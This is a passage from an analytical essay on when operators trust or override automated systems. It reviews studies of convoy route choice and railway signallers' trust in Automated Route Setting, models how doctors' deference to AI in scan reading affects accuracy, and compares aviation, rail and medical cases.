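*In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, uses this accident as the starting point for an experiment with 126 students. Each student chose a route for a military convoy after an automated map recommended one route and an intelligence officer on video recommended another. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, and those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. The links were modest (standardised coefficients of 0.23 and -0.25), and the researchers didn't vary risk or workload, so they can't show that either affected trust. Answers to the workload questionnaire also weren't very consistent with each other.

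Pearson and colleagues measured beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity, but only for the officer. All three beliefs were linked to perceived risk almost equally (0.18, 0.16 and 0.17), so they look more like one general good impression than three separate judgements. The researchers used a different questionnaire for the map, so the study can't show whether students thought the officer was more benevolent than the map.

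### Signallers and a machine that sets routes

On parts of the British railway network, a system called Automated Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which late train should go first. It doesn't display the route it is about to choose, so a signaller has to predict what it will do and step in beforehand if they disagree. They can set a route themselves, disable the system on one stretch of track, or turn it off entirely.

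*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes a study of 21 railway signallers, all with at least five years' experience of automatic route setting (ARS). A researcher recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes, then asked them to rate 19 statements about ARS. On average, they spent 48 per cent of the time monitoring and 9 per cent intervening. The share spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent, although signallers at the same workstation handled nearly the same trains.

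Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who intervened least with those who intervened most at similar workstations. Those who intervened least trusted the system more and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They also rated it as more reliable and predictable, but the groups didn't differ significantly in their ratings of its competence. The researchers concluded that, contrary to most laboratory work, understanding may matter more to trust than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems.

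The study offers reasonable evidence, given its small size, that understanding matters, but only weak evidence that it matters more than competence. Signallers all agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions and strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. If everyone rates competence nearly the same, those ratings can't explain why some signallers intervene more than others. Competence may have mattered so much that it determined when all of them used the system.

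The main comparison involved only 13 people, eight low interveners and five high. The researchers also ran 57 tests on individual statements. Nine were significant, and we would expect about three by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it could explain any one result. A single 90-minute session also may not represent a person well. The researchers watched one signaller twice at the same workstation, and although trains ran smoothly on both days, the signaller intervened far more on one day than on the other.

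The direction of causation is also uncertain. Signallers who understand ARS can tell when to leave it alone, but those who rarely intervene may see too few surprising decisions to doubt their understanding. Balfe and colleagues didn't record whether each intervention reduced delays, so we don't know whether the signallers who rarely intervened were well calibrated or complacent.

Signallers were asked whether they were confident that ARS was right when it made a routing decision they were uncertain about, which is close to our operator's problem. Those who spent more time on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading, were more likely to say they were. This suggests that people who defer to a machine when in doubt also watch it less, as Muir and Moray found in their simulated plant. But a signaller unsure about a route is questioning a plan, and usually hasn't seen anything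 that contradicts the machine.

### Reading medical images with AI

Disagreements are more perceptual when a doctor examines a scan with an AI system. The AI may mark tissue as suspicious where the doctor sees nothing wrong, or fail to mark a tumour that the doctor sees. The AI may detect patterns too faint for a person to notice, but it has no separate sensor, such as a gas detector, to add information that isn't in the scan. Both rely on the same image, so a blurred scan can mislead them both.

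Average accuracy can hide what happens in these disagreements. Suppose a doctor and an AI each classify 90 per cent of scans correctly as healthy or diseased, with independent errors. In 1,000 scans, they disagree on 180. The doctor is right on 90 of those and the AI on the other 90. The effect of the AI depends on how often the doctor gives up correct readings and how often the doctor gives up wrong ones.

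| Correct readings given up | Wrong readings given up | Patients who lose a correct reading | Patients who gain one | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 27 | 63 | 93.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 45 | 45 | 90.0% |
| 53% | 72% | 48 | 65 | 91.7% |

In the second row, the AI seems to make no difference, although the doctor changed the reading for 90 patients. The third row uses the rates implied by the first drone experiment, so it only illustrates how accuracy can improve while dozens of patients lose a correct diagnosis.

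A doctor who abandons a correct finding of cancer because the AI marked nothing may send home someone who needs treatment. Abandoning a correct all-clear is less dangerous, since it usually leads to more tests, which are unpleasant but rarely fatal.

Vodrahalli and colleagues report how much the advice shifted dermatologists' judgments, but not how often the doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis. To measure the latter, a hospital would have to record the doctor's reading before displaying the AI's, then establish the right answer independently. If the AI's marks appear with the scan, there is no first reading to compare.

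Doctors also get faster feedback on an AI's false alarms than on its misses. A biopsy may reveal a false alarm within days, but hospitals don't usually biopsy tissue that looks healthy, so a doctor may learn of a missed cancer only years later, if the patient comes back to the same hospital. An AI that missed many tumours could therefore seem more accurate to its users than one that raised many false alarms.

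### How the cases differ

| Case | Machine's sensor advantage | Time to decide | Authority to override | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disoriented pilot and instruments | Large without a visible horizon | Often seconds | Pilot | Clear once the horizon is visible, but possibly too late |
| Auto-GCAS | Large if the pilot is disoriented or unconscious, small if they are alert and can see the ground | Almost none | Pilot, mainly by switching it off beforehand | Pilot feels the pull-up but can't see what would have happened without it |
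| TCAS at Überlingen | Large, because it had coordinated with the other aircraft | 36 seconds | Crew | None before the collision |
| Railway signalling | Small, because signallers can see the same trains and may know about other problems | Usually enough to act before the train arrives | Signaller, for one route or the whole system | Delays are visible, but not those that another choice would have caused |
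| Medical images | None from a separate sensor, though the AI may find fainter patterns | Usually minutes or longer | Doctor | Quick after a biopsy, slow after an all-clear |

In the three aviation cases, the machine can have a large advantage over the pilot, who has little time to act. Aviation authorities therefore settle the choice in advance, through training, a rule about TCAS or a system that acts automatically. An explanation during the emergency would come too late, but pilots can learn beforehand why the machine might contradict them. Signallers and doctors usually have time to investigate, and their own judgement often adds useful information that would be lost under a fixed rule to obey the machine.

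None of these studies of working systems measured whether operators believed that the machine was benevolent or had integrity. We can infer something about both from the F-16. Its rule against interfering with the mission suggests that the designers respected the pilot's aims, and Lyons notes that the good reputation of the people who tested the system helped pilots to accept it. But pilots who trusted those testers may have believed only that they were competent. The railway questionnaire asked about "faith" in ARS, meaning confidence that it would cope with unfamiliar situations, which is closer to a belief about its ability than about its benevolence.
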